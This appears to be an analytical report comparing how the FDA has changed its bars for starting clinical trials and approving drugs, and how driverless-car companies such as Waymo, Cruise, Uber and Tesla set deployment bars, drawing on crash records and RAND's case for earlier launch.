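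Companies get permission for clinical trials much faster in China than in the United States. *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, cites figures that Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, gave in April. By his count, companies took about 380 days in the United States and 220 in China to get from requesting a first meeting with the regulator to receiving permission for a trial.

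The FDA's own review takes up little of that time. The agency has 30 days to object to a proposed trial, which HHS calls comparable to China and Australia. HHS also gives a figure of 380 days for the period that ends when the company submits its application. Companies spend much of that period preparing data, and HHS believes they often prepare more than they need because the FDA has not explained its requirements clearly. For example, some submit long-term studies of how well a drug keeps when the trial will last only a few weeks. HHS expects that asking only for what an early trial needs could save 6 to 12 months. After the FDA's review, ethics approval and contracts with hospitals can take up to another 13 months.

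Clearer instructions and fewer duplicate ethics reviews could save time without making trials riskier, but some of the other changes might make them riskier. Companies have usually tested conventional drugs for toxicity in two animal species before giving them to people. HHS now thinks that one species, or methods that don't use animals, will sometimes be enough. How much risk this adds for volunteers depends on how often the second species reveals a danger that the other tests would miss. HHS promises to maintain safety standards and acknowledges that one of China's more flexible routes involves "some tradeoffs around oversight and quality control".

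The FDA has also started a pilot in which outside research institutions help companies prepare their applications and the agency reviews each part as it arrives. The FDA (2026) gave companies until 30 October to apply. The institutions only advise, so they have less power than Europe's notified bodies. A draft bill from Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, would go further. According to Cooley, it calls for a pilot of third-party oversight and cites Australia's system, in which some trials can begin after a simple notification.

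Making it easier to start a trial is different from lowering the bar for approval. A first trial typically involves a few dozen closely monitored volunteers, while approval can expose millions of people to a drug. Earlier trials also produce evidence about humans sooner, which could improve later decisions.

The competition is different too. A company can take a Phase 1 trial to Shanghai or Melbourne, so the United States loses the work if its rules are slower. But a drug first tested in Shanghai still has to meet the FDA's standard before Americans can buy it. HHS cites a projection that drugs from Chinese companies will make up 35% of FDA approvals by 2040. The United States could therefore lose many early trials to China and still set whatever bar it liked for the finished drugs.

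### One trial instead of two

In February 2026, the FDA lowered a bar for approval when Makary and a deputy, Vinay Prasad, announced that it would normally require one rigorous trial of a new drug. For decades, the agency had interpreted the 1962 law as requiring at least two, so that a second trial could confirm that the first result was not a fluke, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026).

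Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, and half of them work. A drug that works has a 90% chance of passing a trial, and a useless one has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the regulator requires one trial, it approves 450 drugs that work and about 12 that don't. If it requires two independent trials, it approves 405 that work and probably none that don't. The second trial keeps about 12 useless drugs off the market, but it also keeps out 45 useful ones and delays the rest.

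The FDA will still look for other evidence that a drug works. BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026) reports that this could include data on how the drug acts in the body, or results from related diseases or similar drugs. Such evidence can rule out some flukes, though less reliably than a second trial. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace he had worked on products that did very well in a first study and less well in a second.

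The new default also changes less than it seems. Congress had allowed the FDA to rely on a single trial in some cases since 1997, and about 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs approved in the previous five years had depended on one study. Craven (2025), in *FDA offers flexibility, expedited review to first-in-class drugs more often than EMA*, reports a similar share, 59%, for drugs approved between 2013 and 2023 that work in a new way. Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, told the Associated Press that the change would mainly affect drugs for common diseases. More people take those drugs, so a mistake could affect more patients.

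Little evidence suggests that competition with other countries led to this decision. In the press accounts, Makary and Prasad argued that drug research had become more precise and that regulators had other ways to check a result. They predicted a surge in drug development, but the accounts contain no mention of a foreign regulator. The connection with rivals came later, in June, when HHS included new draft guidance on relying on one trial in Operation TrialBlazer, its plan for maintaining American leadership. The FDA lists that guidance separately from its measures to speed up early trials.

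The FDA was stricter about some other products at the time. Its vaccine division, which Prasad led, refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine because it judged the trial insufficient, then agreed a week later when the company promised another study in older people. Prasad had also rejected several gene therapies and other biotech drugs for lack of evidence. American companies faced foreign competition in all these areas, so the views of the FDA's leaders explain where it raised and lowered its bar better than competition does.

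## What happened when driverless-car companies set different bars?

Uber and Cruise each gave up developing driverless taxis after a serious failure, while Waymo, their more cautious rival, became the largest American operator. Waymo lost little by letting Cruise get ahead in San Francisco, so being second was worth a lot in this market. Waymo has expanded quickly since Tesla entered the market in 2025, but its crash record on city streets has not worsened. It has done less well on freeways, and California stopped its freeway driving in November 2026.

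### How each company removed the driver

Companies first test their cars with a trained driver who can take over. Removing that driver is the step most like deployment in the two-developer model, because nobody in the car can then correct a mistake.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began as a Google project in 2009. It made its first trip on public roads without a human driver in 2015, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). In November 2017 it began running cars with nobody in the driver's seat in a suburb of Phoenix, and in October 2020 it opened a driverless service there to the public. By September 2020 its cars had driven themselves more than 20 million miles, but only 74,000 of those miles without a driver on board.

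*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo decided whether its cars were ready to deploy. Engineers replayed recorded trips in simulation, including moments when a human had taken over, to see whether the car would have crashed. They compared the predicted crash rate with a human benchmark, giving most weight to the worst injuries. Waymo considered an ordinary driving test too low a bar. After removing the driver, it started with a small area and few trips.

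Waymo published more detail just before Tesla's launch. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria, which cover subjects such as predicted crashes, cybersecurity, obeying traffic rules and blocking other vehicles. Staff set targets before each review, and a board of senior managers makes the final decision. The board can approve a release but limit its mileage or where it operates. Waymo did not publish the targets, so outsiders can't tell how strict they are.

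Cruise, which General Motors controlled, postponed its planned 2019 taxi service so it could do more testing. In June 2022 it became the first company allowed to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, 14 months before Waymo. Cruise reported in April 2023 that its cars had been in about half as many collisions as human ride-hail drivers over the cars' first million driverless miles.

Uber never removed the driver. In late 2017, however, it cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

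Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a few cars, invited passengers and an employee in the front passenger seat. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced the first rides without these employees in January 2026. Bonk (2026) reported in August that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without them, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. Tesla launched without publishing a list of criteria like Waymo's, so it is hard to tell whether its bar was lower or its cars took longer to reach a similar one.

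### Two failures

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but its software kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross its path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking for whenever the computer was driving. The operator was looking at a phone. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor.

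Uber was relying on the operator to make up for unreliable software. This can be a reasonable way to test only if the operator is likely to catch the software's mistakes, but a person who watches a car drive itself for hours easily stops paying attention.

Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and the company stopped testing everywhere for nine months. It then resumed under stricter conditions than before the crash, with two people in each car and lower speeds. In December 2020 it sold its self-driving business to Aurora, another developer.

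On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted driverless rides nationwide and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cruise's low bar was probably not the only reason it collapsed, since the company might have recovered if regulators had trusted its account of the accident.

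### Did the failures help Waymo?

Cruise's failure helped Waymo a great deal. The two companies had been competing for passengers in San Francisco, and Waymo soon had no driverless competitor there. In May 2025, Favarò and colleagues described Waymo as the only company running fully driverless cars at scale in the United States.

It also caused Waymo some trouble. In January 2024, Waymo asked to expand in California and filed an updated passenger safety plan (Waymo, 2024). The state's taxi regulator suspended the request in February for further review, and a crowd burned one of Waymo's cars in San Francisco the same month. But the regulator approved the expansion on 1 March, so the delay hurt Waymo far less than losing its main rival helped it.

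Uber's crash did more harm to the industry. Toyota and Nvidia paused their road tests, and in surveys by the motoring organisation AAA, the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in spring 2018. Waymo also gained less from the crash, because Uber had no driverless passengers for it to take over. Nine days after the crash, Waymo still announced plans for up to 20,000 more cars, and that October California gave it the state's first permit to test without a driver.

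In both cases, regulators suspended the company that had failed and let its rivals continue, which they could do because each company had its own permit. Separate permits also kept the consequences of each accident from spreading to the other companies, which would have made a rival's failure much more damaging to Waymo.

Passengers can easily switch to another taxi app, so second place was valuable and Cruise's 14-month head start in San Francisco gave it no lasting advantage. Even Uber kept some of the value after it stopped developing its own driverless cars, since passengers in several cities can now book Waymo cars through its app. Developers have little reason to rush in such a market, according to the two-developer model's rule for second-place value.

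Although Waymo was second in some places, it already had a driverless service in Phoenix, more experience than its rivals and a parent company that could afford to wait. Its success may therefore be due as much to its lead and money as to its caution.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and were in 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been. Its cars were in about 182 injury crashes (0.67 per million miles), while human drivers would have been in about 1,023 (3.77 per million miles). Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less common, at about 3 instead of 58.

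Waymo calculates the human rate from police crash records and total mileage in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate to include them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. For its own cars, Waymo counts every crash they are in, whoever was at fault.

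The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo has driven too few miles to compare deaths alone reliably. The results vary by city, from 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco, mainly because human drivers crash much more often in San Francisco.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The study covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin, as Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports, but it had driven little there by then. Waymo's own later figures show 84%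 fewer injury crashes over 21 million miles in Austin.

### Did Waymo lower its bar when Tesla arrived?

A company can cause more accidents by driving more miles, without accepting a less reliable car. Suppose a car causes one fatal crash per 500 million miles. A fleet that drives 10 million miles a year has a 2% chance of causing at least one fatal crash that year, while a fleet that drives 200 million has a 33% chance, even though the risk per mile is the same. If the cars are safer than the drivers they replace, the larger fleet also prevents more deaths.

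Waymo expanded in the year after Tesla's launch, driving about 175 million driverless miles, nearly twice as many as in all the years before. The table compares its crash record with that of human drivers over this period. The first row gives Waymo's figures as EVMagz reported them, and the other rows come from Waymo's updates at 170 million miles, in June 2026 and on its current safety page.

| Data through | Driverless miles | Fewer crashes with serious injury or death | Fewer crashes with an airbag deployment |
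|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 96 million | 91% | 79% |
| December 2025 | 170 million | 92% | 83% |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 94% | 82% |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 95% | 82% |

These are running totals, so a recent decline in safety would show up in them slowly. But if the human crash rate per mile stayed the same, the airbag figures imply that Waymo had about 83% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in the year after Tesla's launch, compared with 79% fewer before it. This estimate is rough because Waymo's mix of cities changed, as did federal crash-reporting rules in June 2025. It shows no sign that Waymo accepted a higher risk per mile on city streets, though Waymo could have loosened its targets while better software kept crashes down.

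Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, five months after Tesla's launch. Competition may have affected that timing, but Waymo had been testing driverless freeway rides with employees since January 2024, so Tesla's launch can't be why the testing began.

In 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo from its freeways, calling the company's driving there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

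Days later, Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including three that California's order did not cover (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The company had recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June (Slashdot, *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely*, 2026).

This was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year. Because it had to stop again after resuming, it probably overestimated how safe its freeway driving had become. Misjudging the probability of failure doesn't prove that Waymo set a lower bar, although a company in a hurry may be quicker to believe that a problem is fixed.

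Crash figures also miss some failures, such as driverless cars stopping in the road. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on this problem, cites news reports of Waymo cars causing chaos during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025 and of one blocking an ambulance crew on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. As fleets grow, a single power cut can strand more cars at once. Waymo's criteria do include target rates for improper stops, and these targets take fleet size into account.

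Tesla was still a small rival. Its driverless total rose from 380,000 miles in late July 2026 to over a million by early September, James (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. Waymo was driving about a million miles every two days. Waymo could have hurried because it expected Tesla to grow, but its twelve criteria make no exception for rivals' actions, unlike some of the AI companies' policies. The evidence therefore fits the explanation that Waymo expanded under roughly the same bar and misjudged freeways, but only its unpublished targets could confirm this.

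### The case for deploying sooner

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argue that a strict bar for driverless cars could lead to hundreds of thousands more deaths. They compare allowing sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. Their 500 scenarios vary how fast the cars improve and how quickly people buy them, among other things. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives this example.

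| | Launch when slightly safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer than human drivers | By 2035 | At launch |
| Cars drive 80% of American miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Launching early saved more lives than waiting over the first 15 years in nearly all the scenarios. According to RAND's summary of the report, waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long run.

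Kalra and Groves assume that cars improve by driving, so that wider use makes them safer sooner. In the example, however, launching 20 years earlier brings the nearly perfect car forward by only about five years. Much of the benefit must therefore come from having safer cars on the road for longer, even if they learn little from use.

Waymo's history suggests that driverless cars can improve a great deal without mass use. On injury crashes, Waymo has passed the 75% mark that Kalra and Groves treated as a strict bar, after driving less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. But it has driven too few miles to have much effect on the number of people who die on American roads, and the deaths that wider use could have prevented are the harm from delay that concerns Kalra and Groves.

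### Objections to an early launch

An early crash could turn the public against the technology. Kalra acknowledged that such a backlash could "grind the industry to a halt" and cause the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the best bar was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

A backlash would have to be severe for waiting to save more lives than an early launch. If it kept the cars off the road until 2040, an early launch would still save about as many lives as waiting, because waiting also means having no cars until then. If a backlash could end the technology for good before it saved anyone, waiting would save more lives on average only if the chance of this was above 47%, because waiting would save 580,000 lives and an early launch without a backlash would save 1.1 million. This assumes that nearly perfect cars would cause no backlash.

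The crashes of 2018 and 2023 set back the companies responsible but did not stop the industry. These crashes are limited evidence because the fleets were small. A software fault that killed many people in one day could provoke a much stronger reaction.

Another objection is that a car 10% safer than the average driver may be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. A careful driver who switched to such a car could be worse off, even if deaths fell nationally. Webb and colleagues based Waymo's benchmark on a safe driver's behaviour, partly to avoid comparing the car only with people at their worst. A 10% improvement is also hard to prove before launch, because it takes so many miles to measure rare crashes. Kalra herself said that no one yet knew how to demonstrate it, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*.

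RAND's comparison leaves out competition, because Kalra and Groves consider one launch rule for the whole market. When companies choose their own launch dates, an early launcher keeps most of what it learns on the road but shares the damage from a backlash with its rivals. It may therefore launch sooner than would save the most lives. Waymo now carries far more passengers than Tesla, so if a Tesla crash led to a national ban on driverless cars, Waymo would lose more business than Tesla would.
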